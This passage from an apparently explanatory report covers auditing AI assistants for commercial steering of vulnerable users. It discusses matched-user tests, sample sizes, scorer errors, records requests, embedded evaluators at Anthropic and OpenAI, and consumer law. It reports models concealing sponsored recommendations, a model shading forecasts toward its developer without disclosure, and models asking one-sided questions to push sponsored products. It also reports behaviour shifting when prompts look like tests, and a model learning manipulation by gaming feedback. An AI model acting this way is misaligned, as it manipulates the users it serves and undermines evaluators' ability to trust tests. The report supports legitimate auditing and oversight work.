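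The pair can also be one person at two times. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) used 800 real households from an American survey. The researchers kept each household's 2007 finances and changed only the answer to a question about risk, using either the 2007 answer or the one the same person gave in 2009. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) studied psychological profiles of 1,667 Reddit users and found that 74% of the variation was within the same person across contexts. An examiner could therefore learn more from testing the assistant with the programmer before and after she loses her job than from inventing another user who is always vulnerable.

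### Giving the assistant the trait

The simplest way to convey a trait is to state it, but people also reveal traits in how they write. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for financial advice, then submitted the requests to GPT-5.2. The model advised men to hold more of their money in stock funds than women. Adding labels such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical requests produced only a third of this gap, and the rest came from differences in what men and women had written.

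An examiner who changed only the label would have missed two-thirds of the difference. But if she also changes the wording, she can't be sure that both users asked for the same thing. She can run both tests, first adding labels to identical requests and then using requests that real novices and experts wrote. Choukhmane and colleagues found that the model also recommended fewer stocks to people with low financial literacy, even though it was not given their literacy scores.

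Some traits reach the assistant only through earlier conversations. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people paste the same prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time with no user history and 35% of the time in real accounts. When the researchers tried to imitate real accounts, adding old conversations from a public dataset produced too little variety in the recommendations, and adding a written description of the user often produced too much. A test that relies on such descriptions may exaggerate how much an assistant adapts to its users.

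To test memory, the examiner can hold several ordinary conversations as each user without telling the assistant what to save. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tested four commercial or publicly available systems this way, after checking what each had saved. Without that check, identical answers might mean only that the assistant never saved the breakup. Each invented user also needs her own account, or details about one will affect the other's answers.

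### Sending and repeating the request

Both users should send the same request at nearly the same time, from the same country and on the same plan. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used software that prepared every chat window before submitting the prompts within seconds of each other. Each prompt went into a new chat, and the researchers turned off web search where they could. An examiner testing memory has to leave memory on, but can copy the rest of the procedure.

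She then has to repeat the request, because an assistant may answer the same person differently each time. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, took 117 requests for product recommendations that real people had typed into chatbots, such as which phone to buy. They submitted each one three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. For each pair of answers, they calculated

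overlap = products in both answers ÷ products in either answer

The average overlap was 42% for AI Overviews, 29% for Gemini and 18% for ChatGPT. Two lists of five phones that share one or two phones would overlap by about 18%. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Still, ChatGPT's answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from AI Overviews' answers. The chatbot sessions were logged out and had no history, so personalization can't explain the changes.

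An examiner who asks an assistant to recommend a phone, once as a novice and once as an expert, and gets two different phones has learned almost nothing, because the answers can also vary by chance. Adding a third user identical to one of the first two helps reveal that variation. If the identical users' answers differ as much as the novice's and the expert's, the examiner has found only chance variation.

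An assistant's way of presenting products can be more stable than its choice of products. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. An examiner could check whether novices get such wording more often than experts do, even if the recommended products keep changing.

### Scoring and comparing the answers

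Raters can miss a harm if they don't know who received the answer. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), professionals in finance and healthcare created profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. A language model rated the safety of the same answers with and without the profiles. For highly vulnerable people, the average rating was 5 out of 7 without a profile and 3 with one. The exact numbers depend on the rating model, and the researchers had not formally validated its ratings against those of human judges.

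In a matched test, scorers who know that one user is vulnerable may give two identical answers different scores, and the examiner will report a gap that the assistant didn't cause. She can avoid this by having the answers scored twice. Scorers who don't know which user got which answer can determine whether the answers differ, and others who have read the profiles can judge whether the difference is harmful.

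The measured rate also depends on the scorer. In *Just Ask for a Table*, three language models classified the same 1,000 answers about flights, and the share marked as recommending the sponsored flight was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the model. If the same scorer classifies both users' answers, much of this error should cancel out when the examiner compares them, but she can't safely compare her overall rate with one from a study that used a different scorer.

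Testers need to compare answers given to different users, because even a close reading of one answer can miss what influenced it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was considering OpenAI. The model mostly failed to disclose this influence, and a user who saw only one of the answers had no way to notice it.

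### Why averages miss targeting

Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers to 2% of its users 80% of the time, and to everyone else 1% of the time. Its overall rate of harmful answers is

0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 1% = 2.6%

A company could report this figure truthfully, and few readers would suspect that some users get harmful answers most of the time.

Testing random users doesn't help much. An examiner would need 149 of them for a 95% chance of including even one from the targeted 2%, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. That user would have a 20% chance of getting a harmless answer, and one or two of the other 148 would probably get a harmful one. If the examiner invents two users who differ only in the targeted trait and sends 20 requests from each, she can expect about 16 harmful answers for the user with the trait and probably none for the other. But she has to guess the trait, and a test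 built on the wrong one may find nothing.

Averages can also hide groups with opposite results. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), personalized answers won 45.2% of comparisons with ordinary ones overall, but 62.8% for expressive users and 38.1% for users who respond only lightly.

### How many answers are enough

Statisticians usually plan a test so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none (its significance level). If the two users' true rates of harmful answers are *p* and *q*, the number of answers needed from each is roughly

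7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level.

| Rates to tell apart | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 55% and 15% | 19 |
| 64.1% and 48.6% | 157 |
| 12% and 8% | 880 |
| 55% and 50% | about 1,560 |

The second row uses the average rates at which models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off and poorer travelers. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated that test with 100 trials per model, or about 50 for each kind of traveler. A test that small has only about a 35% chance of detecting a gap the size of the one between those averages, so it is unsurprising that only three of the ten models individually showed a statistically significant gap. The other seven results are weak evidence of equal treatment. The three significant gaps were between 21 and 24 points, probably because only an unusually large gap can reach significance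 in so few trials.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If the examiner sends the car-repair question 157 times from each user, she will learn a lot about car repairs and little about medical bills or rent. She should spread the trials over many requests and analyze them by request, as Wang, Baumann and colleagues did. They also corrected for making 63 comparisons. If no real differences existed, about three of those would still look significant at the 5% level. An examiner who tests 20 traits and reports only the one that showed a significant difference has the same problem, so she should write down her main comparison before she starts.

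### Turning the incentive on and off

A gap between two users may have nothing to do with money. Some models give less educated people worse answers even when nobody profits. To separate this weakness from commercial steering, the examiner can test both users with the incentive on and off, as Jiang and colleagues did with their hidden sales goal. Here is an invented result:

| Share of answers with poor advice | Incentive off | Incentive on | Increase |
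|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable user | 12% | 55% | 43 points |
| Skilled user | 8% | 15% | 7 points |

With the incentive on, the vulnerable user's rate of poor advice is 40 percentage points higher than the skilled user's. Without the incentive, the gap is 4 points. The other 36 points arise because the incentive raises the rate by 43 points for the vulnerable user and by 7 for the skilled one.

The examiner would need about 34 answers in each of the four groups to detect an effect this large. Smaller effects require more. When rates are near 50%, detecting a 10-point gap between two users takes about 790 answers in total. Detecting a 10-point effect in the on/off test takes about 3,140, because the examiner is comparing two differences, each with its own random error.

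The calculation also removes constant bias in the scoring. If a scorer marks every answer to the vulnerable user as worse, both figures in the top row rise, but the difference between them stays about the same.

When the examiner uses a model through the developer interface, which programmers use to send it requests, she can write the system prompt herself and introduce the incentive with a single sentence.

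In a consumer app, an outside tester can only approximate switching the company's financial incentive on and off. She could compare products that earn the company a commission with similar ones that don't, if she can find out which are which. She could also compare OpenAI's free plan with a paid plan that has no ads, but the paid plan may use a different model. Turning off ad personalization tests the effect of the user's profile and past activity, but it doesn't remove the incentive to show ads, because the app still shows ads based on the current conversation.

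### Errors in the examiner's own software

An examiner's own software can produce a false result that looks reasonable. Andreas Maier's team describes three such errors in *Just Ask for a Table*. The team found them only because its first results disagreed with the published ones.

The team had limited the scoring model to 64 tokens (pieces of text) per answer. The model used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software labeled every trial "unclear". The software reported that models recommended the sponsored flight 4.7% of the time, while the original study implied about 65%. The team raised the limit to 1,024 tokens.

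Several models also put their answers in a part of the output reserved for reasoning. The software didn't read that part, so it saved blanks, which the scorer never judged.

The third error was in measuring whether assistants hid that a flight was sponsored. The scorer could read the assistant's private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and it counted those words as telling the customer. The measured concealment rate was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

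These errors could also create a false gap between matched users. If a model reasons longer about a distressed person's request, its answers to that person may be blank more often. The examiner should count blank and unclear answers separately for each user and read a sample of the raw text. She can also give the scorer a few answers she wrote herself, some harmful and some harmless, to check that it can tell them apart.

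### Testing the app that people use

Researchers usually prefer the developer interface because it is cheaper and gives them more control. But a consumer app may add hidden instructions, filters and search tools, so its answers can differ. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues submitted each request to the ChatGPT app and, a fraction of a second later, to OpenAI's developer interface. On average, the two answers shared only 12% of their displayed source websites. For Gemini, the figure was 14.8%.

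For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had a language model play users with delusions or conspiracy theories in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the developer interface as in the app. ChatGPT-5 showed more in the app, though the difference was smaller, so an examiner can't apply one correction to developer-interface results to estimate how the app behaves. When the researchers retested the same model through the developer interface two months later, its behavior had reversed. Tests with the incentive on and off should therefore run at the same time, since an update between them could look like steering.

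Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried to make the developer interface behave like the app by adding publicly circulated system prompts and changing the settings. This sometimes helped but didn't reliably make the two match. A sensible plan is to look for possible effects through the developer interface, where tests are easier to run, and confirm the important ones in the app. Confirmation can be slow, because the researchers sent at most 150 requests every three hours to avoid overloading the service or looking like a bot. At that rate, detecting a five-point difference between two users with 1,560 answers each would take about 62 hours.

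### Unrealistic users and models that notice a test

A model may behave differently if a request looks like a test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied which pronouns six open-weight models used for people with physical traits such as long hair. Making the wording more like a typical bias test changed the preferred pronoun in about half the cases, usually toward "they", which made the models look less biased. Test wording can also make a model look worse. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) reports that rewriting test-like prompts as ordinary requests reduced deception by about 36% in one Llama model.

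Matching the users offers some protection because both requests look equally artificial, but it fails if the vulnerable user's extra sentence reveals the test. "I am a recovering gambling addict in severe financial distress" sounds like a safety test. A real person might write "payday's not till the 30th and I've already borrowed off my sister." The examiner can check her wording by showing a model one of her conversations and a real one and asking which is the test, a method described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). If the model usually identifies the test, she should rewrite her conversation.

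A realistic test may also need more than one message. Kirgis and colleagues found that two sets of conversations could have nearly the same average amount of a behavior but develop very differently from turn to turn. Longer conversations are harder to match because each simulated user reacts to the assistant's answers, so the two users soon discuss different things. The examiner can give both users the same scripted messages, which keeps the comparison fair but makes the conversation less natural.

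### What the assistant chooses to ask

An assistant can influence a purchase before it recommends anything. Suppose one pair of headphones is more comfortable, another sounds better, and both have the same battery life. An assistant that earns a commission on the comfortable pair can ask, "Which matters more to you, comfort or battery life?" The customer truthfully answers comfort and never gets to mention that she cares most about sound.

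*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* tested this with invented products and customers. One model wrote a question, and a second model recommended a product without being told which one was sponsored. The second model chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases after a neutral question. This stayed at 40% when the researchers mentioned the commercial incentive to the first model, but rose to 70% when they told it to leave out the rival's main strength. Compared with the neutral question, the one-sided question left the customer worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

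An examiner who read only the recommendations could have missed this. A scoring model reviewed 20 of the cases with one-sided questions and rated every recommendation consistent with what the customer had said, even though five of the customers ended up with a clearly worse product. When the same model checked whether the question covered the important differences between the products, it flagged all 20 cases.

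The examiner should save the whole conversation and list which features the assistant asked each user about. Skilled users may be less affected, because someone who knows headphones can bring up sound quality without being asked. The study didn't test this, and it used only two products with three features each, so its percentages are weak evidence about real shopping.

### Conversations from real users

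Real users can supply histories that an examiner would struggle to invent. ChatGPT lets people download their conversations, and some are willing to share them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European law to request their data from OpenAI. Some also shared records of which answers they had rated. Such records could show whether vulnerable people give good ratings to answers that harm them.

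Donated conversations have no matched partner. If a lonely donor got worse advice than a cheerful one, the two probably also asked different questions. The examiner can use the conversations to find suspicious patterns and natural wording, then test those patterns with invented users. She could also ask volunteers to paste the same request into their own accounts, as Wang, Ho and Koyejo did, which keeps the assistant's real memory of each person. Those researchers limited the task to 13 prompts because people dropped out of longer ones. If 2% of users are targeted, 800 volunteers would include only about 16 targeted users.

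The true number might be even lower, because people in crisis may be less likely to volunteer. Public collections of chatbot conversations have a similar bias. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users dominate WildChat, a widely used collection.

### Ethical and contractual limits

The main reason to invent vulnerable users is to avoid experimenting on real ones. An examiner shouldn't ask someone with a gambling problem to test whether an assistant will encourage him to bet. Volunteers can paste harmless requests, but they should know the risks before they share anything.

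Conversations need protection even after users consent. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) links WildChat conversations that probably came from the same person, but releases only the links and its own labels, without the text. If someone later asks WildChat to remove a conversation, no second copy remains in circulation.

Testers shouldn't give invented users a real person's details, because a chatbot may share them with other companies. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that three chatbots sent the text of conversations to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records how people use websites, and that 15 shared conversation links or identifiers with outside companies.

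A test can also affect people who aren't part of it. Clicking an ad may cost a small shop money. Pressing thumbs up or down could influence later training, since a few hundred ratings from one user changed a model's behavior in an earlier experiment. The examiner should avoid both unless she is testing them.

Companies' terms of service may forbid automated requests, false account details or attempts to get around usage limits. An examiner who breaks them risks losing her accounts halfway through the test and could face a legal claim, so she should get legal advice first. Permission from the company would remove these risks, but a company that knows which accounts are hers can treat them well. To prevent this, she can ask for permission to test during a period of several months without identifying the accounts.

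Examiners in Europe may soon rely less on such permission. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that on August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The designation requires independent audits and access to data for researchers.

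## Asking the company for the right records

An outside tester can find out how an assistant treats users she invented, but not how many real customers got the same treatment or what the company earned from each of them. If she finds an assistant pushing expensive loans on people who mention a breakup, the company's records could show whether that happened to 40 people last year or to 40,000.

Regulators had the same problem with sportsbooks. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission has published the letters it sent to operators for its study of betting limits. An examiner can adapt those letters.

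### Translating the Massachusetts request

| What Massachusetts requested from sportsbooks | What to request from the company behind an assistant |
|---|---|
| Number of registered customers, and number with the default stake factor | Number of active accounts on each plan, and number that got the plan's standard treatment |
| Stake factor | Usage cap, model assigned, ads, offers and sponsored recommendations |
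| Closing line value | A measure of skill that fits the product |
| Whether the customer had a VIP host | Discounts, credits and messages meant to keep the user |
| Not requested for each account | Revenue by source, and the cost of serving the account |
| Not requested for each account | Signs of vulnerability that the company already records |
| The same details for the same accounts about six months later | The same, plus a dated log of every change in between |

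A stake factor sums up much of a customer's treatment in one number, but an assistant's treatment of a user has several parts, and the examiner needs records of each. A company might raise a user's cap while moving her to a cheaper model, and a record of the cap alone wouldn't show the change of model. The examiner also needs to know which product experiments each account was in, because random assignment in a trial could otherwise look like targeting.

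The request should cover a random sample of all accounts. Massachusetts only counted the customers with default limits, so its study missed any skilled bettors among them. A random sample may still contain too few vulnerable people. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300 of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined. If accounts followed the same pattern, a sample of 10,000 would include only about 33 severely vulnerable users, so the examiner should request extra accounts from such users.

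Skill is the hardest item to translate. Closing line value works because the betting market supplies a benchmark, and nobody publishes a closing line for laptops. For a shopping assistant, the examiner could use

overpayment = (price paid − cheapest equivalent price) ÷ cheapest equivalent price

A user who pays $120 for headphones available elsewhere for $100 has overpaid by 20%. Someone whose average overpayment stays near zero is probably a skilled shopper. But a user may overpay because the assistant hid the cheaper offer, and the company would then label her unskilled because of its own behavior. The examiner can reduce this problem by using purchases from before the study period, or purchases the user made without the assistant.

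The examiner has to ask how the company decides which users to pursue in order to find its equivalent of a VIP host. In April 2025, the commission asked sportsbooks whether hosts earned commissions, whether anyone checked what a customer could afford before assigning a host, and what hosts did when a customer stopped replying. It also requested their training manuals. An AI company should explain whether the software that chooses offers is scored higher when users renew, whether anything checks for signs of harm before an offer goes out, and what the app sends to people who stop opening it. The system prompt is the closest equivalent to a host's training manual, so the examiner should request every version the company used during the period.

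Commission staff later suggested adding the number of bets and the total amount each customer had staked. Neither figure shows what a customer was worth to the company. For an AI assistant, the examiner should request subscription fees, ad revenue, commissions and paid extras separately, along with the cost of answering each user. Otherwise a heavy user on a flat-rate plan may look profitable when the company is losing money on her.

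Records from a second date help show whether the service treats a user differently when her situation changes, but two snapshots can't show which change came first. Suppose the programmer loses her job in March, and her records show no loan offers in January but several in July. Only a dated log can show whether the offers began in February or the day after she told the assistant she had lost her job.

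### Records that betting regulators did not need

A stake factor already records how a company treats someone, but an assistant's treatment of a user may exist only in its answers. The examiner therefore also needs records of what produced those answers.

She should first ask for the scores the company used in training, the weight given to each, and a sample of the conversations it scored. Training can produce targeting that nobody planned, so targeting can occur even when a company sincerely says it has no such policy.

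She also needs to know which user traits the model had access to. The best evidence is the complete input for a sample of real answers, including the system prompt, saved memories and any profile, because a design document may be out of date. Her request should also cover other software that makes decisions about the user. A company could truthfully say that its model is never given a customer's debts, while a separate program uses them to choose the model's system prompt.

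Product experiments can be the most revealing records, because the company has already compared two versions of the assistant on real people. Suppose it tests a new way of recommending purchases on 100,000 users, and the share who later regret a purchase falls from 3.0% to 2.9%. Among the 2,000 vulnerable users in the test, however, the share rises from 6% to 14%, or from 120 people to 280, while the number among everyone else falls from 2,880 to 2,620. Based on the overall rate, the company can call the test a success and release the new version.

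The examiner should ask for results for the worst-affected group as well as the average. If the company sorts users into 100 groups, one will look bad by chance, so she can use half the users to find the worst group and the other half to check whether that group is harmed there too. She should also request results for versions the company abandoned, to see whether the company knew about a harm before releasing something similar.

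### Reading revenue and harm together

Suppose an assistant earns commissions from lenders, and the examiner obtains a year of records for 100,000 accounts. She counts a loan as overpriced if the assistant could have shown the user an equivalent, cheaper loan for which he qualified. All the figures are invented:

| Group | Accounts | Profit per account | Asked about loans, per 1,000 accounts | Took an overpriced loan, per 1,000 accounts | Took an overpriced loan, share of those who asked |
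|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 10,000 | $9 | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Vulnerable | 5,000 | $31 | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 85,000 | $12 | 50 | 4 | 8% |

Vulnerable users hold 5% of the accounts but generate about 12% of the profit and take out 29% of the overpriced loans. They are 7.5 times as likely as ordinary users to take one out.

Part of this has an innocent explanation, because people short of money ask about loans more often, and here vulnerable users ask three times as often as ordinary ones. If that explained everything, 8% of the vulnerable users who asked would have taken an overpriced loan, or 12 per 1,000 accounts. The actual figure is 30 per 1,000, which amounts to 90 extra people. With 750 vulnerable users asking, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

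The examiner still has to check what the assistant told users. If it put the cheaper loan first for everyone, the vulnerable users may have chosen the expensive one because it paid out the same day. If it put the cheaper loan first for most ordinary users but few vulnerable ones, the assistant's behavior is the more likely reason they chose the expensive one. She also has to check when the company labeled each user. A company that labels people vulnerable because they took an expensive loan will find many expensive loans in that group, no matter how its assistant behaves.

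If an overpriced loan pays the company $160 more in commission than a cheaper one, the 90 extra loans brought in $14,400 more. That is about 1% of the profit from these accounts, so the company's finance staff could easily miss it, as could an examiner who looks only for a large, suspicious source of revenue.

### Measuring vulnerability without creating a new danger

To fill in the "vulnerable" row, someone has to decide which users are addicted, distressed or desperate for money. This information is sensitive, and a company that compiles it for an audit could later use it to sell things, just as a sportsbook can use a risk score to choose which customers to protect or pursue.

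The examiner should begin with labels the company already has. OpenAI, for example, uses software that predicts age, and a company may keep records of when its assistant directed someone to a crisis line. These records are incomplete, but using them doesn't require new inferences about users' health. For traits the company doesn't record, an independent researcher could survey volunteers and link their answers to their accounts without giving the answers to the company.

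The examiner rarely needs names or conversations to make the comparison. The company can run her calculations on its own computers and give her only totals for each group, while she inspects the code and a small sample of redacted records. It should merge very small groups, since a row describing three people could identify one of them. It should also keep any new labels away from its advertising and sales staff and delete them when the audit ends.

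Imperfect labels make exploitation look milder than it is. Suppose half the accounts labeled vulnerable in the loan example had belonged to ordinary users. Out of every 1,000 accounts with that label, 100 would have asked about loans instead of 150, and 17 would have taken an overpriced one instead of 30. The measured rate among those who asked would have fallen from 20% to 17%, and the gap with ordinary users from 12 percentage points to 9. A small gap based on poor labels is therefore weak evidence that an assistant treats people equally.

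### Checking what the company hands over

A company that chooses its own definition of skill can hide a problem, for example by counting all its heaviest users as skilled.

Massachusetts left operators this kind of discretion. Its request defined a closing line value report only as a comparison between a customer's odds and the closing odds, without saying whether operators should remove their margin. In Nora's case, that choice determined whether her advantage was calculated as 5% or 10%. The commission told operators to contact it within two days if its terms didn't match theirs. An examiner should use that conversation to find out which scores the company already keeps, such as a customer's predicted value or sensitivity to price, then request the raw data behind them and calculate skill in at least two ways.

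Companies can also be selective about what they provide voluntarily. The examiner can guard against this by choosing the accounts herself. The company first fixes the complete list, and she then requests every account whose number ends in, say, 37. If the numbers are random, she gets about 1% of the accounts, and their revenue should be roughly 1% of the total in the company's financial records.

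If she has already tested the assistant from outside, she can also check the company's records against the ads and recommendations her test accounts received. She can include those accounts in a longer list when she requests the records, without saying which ones are hers. If ads she saw are missing from the file, she has reason to doubt the rest of it.

Confidentiality is harder to deal with. A company may cooperate only if the examiner promises, as the Massachusetts commission did, to keep its data secret. Before she starts, the examiner can at least insist on the right to publish group totals, list what the company refused to provide, and explain how each refusal affected her conclusions.

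### Who has inside access in late 2026

Two AI companies have recently let outside assessors work inside them. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and can use much the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what information qualifies.

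The Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data as one of the categories. Much of the evidence in an audit of how a company treats its customers would be customer data, so the examiner would have to settle in advance whether the category includes group totals.

Companies may redact a lot of material even when it doesn't concern customers. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR did have the right to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material.

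The arrangement's stated purpose is safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that embedded evaluators should verify safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models and their training are aligned (quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges, 2026). METR wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that its work with AI companies aims to assess the risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems. Neither description includes usage caps, retention offers or the profit from different groups of users.

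Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check, because Anthropic can revoke its access and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The objection about access would be even more serious in a commercial audit, where an unwelcome finding could cost the company revenue.

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assessment, the program lets METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire see training data, source code, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, according to the announcement as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The program focuses first on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

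Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Goodfire will study models' inner workings to help monitor and debug training. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Because METR will have access to the model's answers during training, it could in principle compare how the model treated different kinds of users. But OpenAI may train on customers' ratings in a different run, and METR's announced task doesn't include such a comparison.

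The closest example is a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Such a review could show whether OpenAI checks for manipulation of vulnerable users, but not which customers received manipulative answers or whether OpenAI made money from those answers.

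The assessors also lack some of the access a commercial audit would need. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Messages between product and advertising staff might explain why the company ran an experiment or ignored its results. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

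None of the announced assignments covers the commercial treatment of users, but Transluce's terms let it request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant that access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce could request the results of OpenAI's manipulation tests, broken down by type of user. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

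## Choosing rules that could prevent or punish it

An audit changes little unless somebody can act on its findings. Several kinds of law could apply to an assistant that exploits vulnerable users, and a hypothetical case shows how much the evidence each requires differs.

Elena has lost her job and needs $500 for rent. She tells a free AI assistant that she hasn't slept for days and asks what to do. The assistant recommends a payday lender, which pays the assistant's company $80 for each new borrower. Elena pays the lender a $75 fee every two weeks, and after ten payments she has spent $750 and still owes the $500. Omar, whose finances are the same, asks for a table of every way to borrow $500, including those that earn the company nothing. He finds a credit union loan that costs $55 in total. Elena would have qualified for it too, so the recommendation has cost her an extra $695 so far.

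Before choosing a law, the examiner should send the assistant Elena's question while posing as a calm user with the same finances. If that user also gets the payday loan, the assistant has a bad default that harms anyone who doesn't know what to ask. If only Elena gets it, the assistant is responding to her distress, and laws against exploiting vulnerable people are easier to apply. Laws against hidden commissions can apply in either case.

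### Bans on exploitation

If Elena lived in the European Union, the closest fit would be Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behavior in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect alone is enough, a company can break this rule even if its assistant learned to exploit vulnerable users in training.

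This clause covers only some types of vulnerability. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission wrote that temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation, but that loneliness doesn't, because anyone can experience it. One of its examples is an algorithm that aims ads for predatory financial products at people in dire financial trouble. Elena's lost job therefore probably qualifies. The clause might not protect a man who got the same recommendation because he mentioned a breakup.

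A regulator would also have to show that the assistant changed what Elena did. Matched tests with the commission on and off can show that the payment changed the advice, but not that Elena would otherwise have gone to the credit union. Her conversation with the assistant might help show that, for instance if she had asked about credit unions and the assistant talked her out of using one. The harm must also be significant, but the article sets no dollar figure. Losing $695 is more serious for someone with no income than for most people.

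Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulative or deceptive techniques whoever the user is, so it could cover the man with the breakup. The regulator would have to prove that the assistant appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision. The Commission's guidelines note that a system can learn to manipulate by gaming human feedback in training, as Williams and colleagues' therapy model did.

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies whether or not a company uses AI. The signs of undue influence it lists include exploiting a misfortune grave enough to impair the customer's judgment, "of which the trader is aware". Elena told the assistant about her misfortune, but the company could argue that it wasn't aware of it because no employee read her message. The directive doesn't settle whether a company is aware of what customers tell its software.

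A claim about the hidden commission would be simpler. The directive forbids companies from showing search results without clearly disclosing payments for a higher ranking. A regulator could prove a violation with the answer and the lender's contract, without investigating Elena's state of mind. The regulator would have to persuade a court that an assistant's answer is a search result, but the Commission's decision to treat ChatGPT as a search engine under another law would help.

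Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, British consumer law defines vulnerability more broadly than the AI Act does. It includes a person's circumstances as well as their age, health and credulity, so a breakup could qualify.

The United States has no general federal ban on exploiting vulnerability through AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The FTC can count small losses to many people as substantial injury, so it matters how many took the loan. The company would probably argue that users could avoid the loan, as Omar did by asking for a table. The FTC could answer that users can't reasonably protect themselves from a commission they don't know about.

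In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test their companion chatbots and make money from users' engagement. The FTC can issue such orders without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and it can use them to get records that no outside tester could.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a federal law, fits Elena's situation more closely. It bans "abusive" practices in financial products, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect her interests or of her reasonable reliance on a company to act for her. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that the operator of a comparison tool could break this law by steering people toward certain products because those products earned it more money. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the law remains, and state attorneys general can enforce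 it. The examiner would look for evidence that users relied on the assistant, such as advertisements that call it impartial. She would also have to show that the law covers the assistant's company, which is more likely if the assistant helps arrange the loan.

| Rule | Key evidence and who holds it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Conversations and training scores, held by the company; matched tests, held by the examiner | Fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
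| EU consumer law | Elena's conversation, which she and the company hold; the commission contract, held by the company and the lender | Fines, and compensation for Elena |
| British consumer law | The same | Fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue; the regulator can seek compensation for customers |
| FTC unfairness test | Number of borrowers and their losses, held by the company and lenders | Order to stop; refunds usually take a further court case |
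| US ban on abusive financial practices | The company's advertising, which is public; its payment records | Refunds and penalties |

The European Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalization. The Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so regulators can't use the act yet.

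### Notice rules

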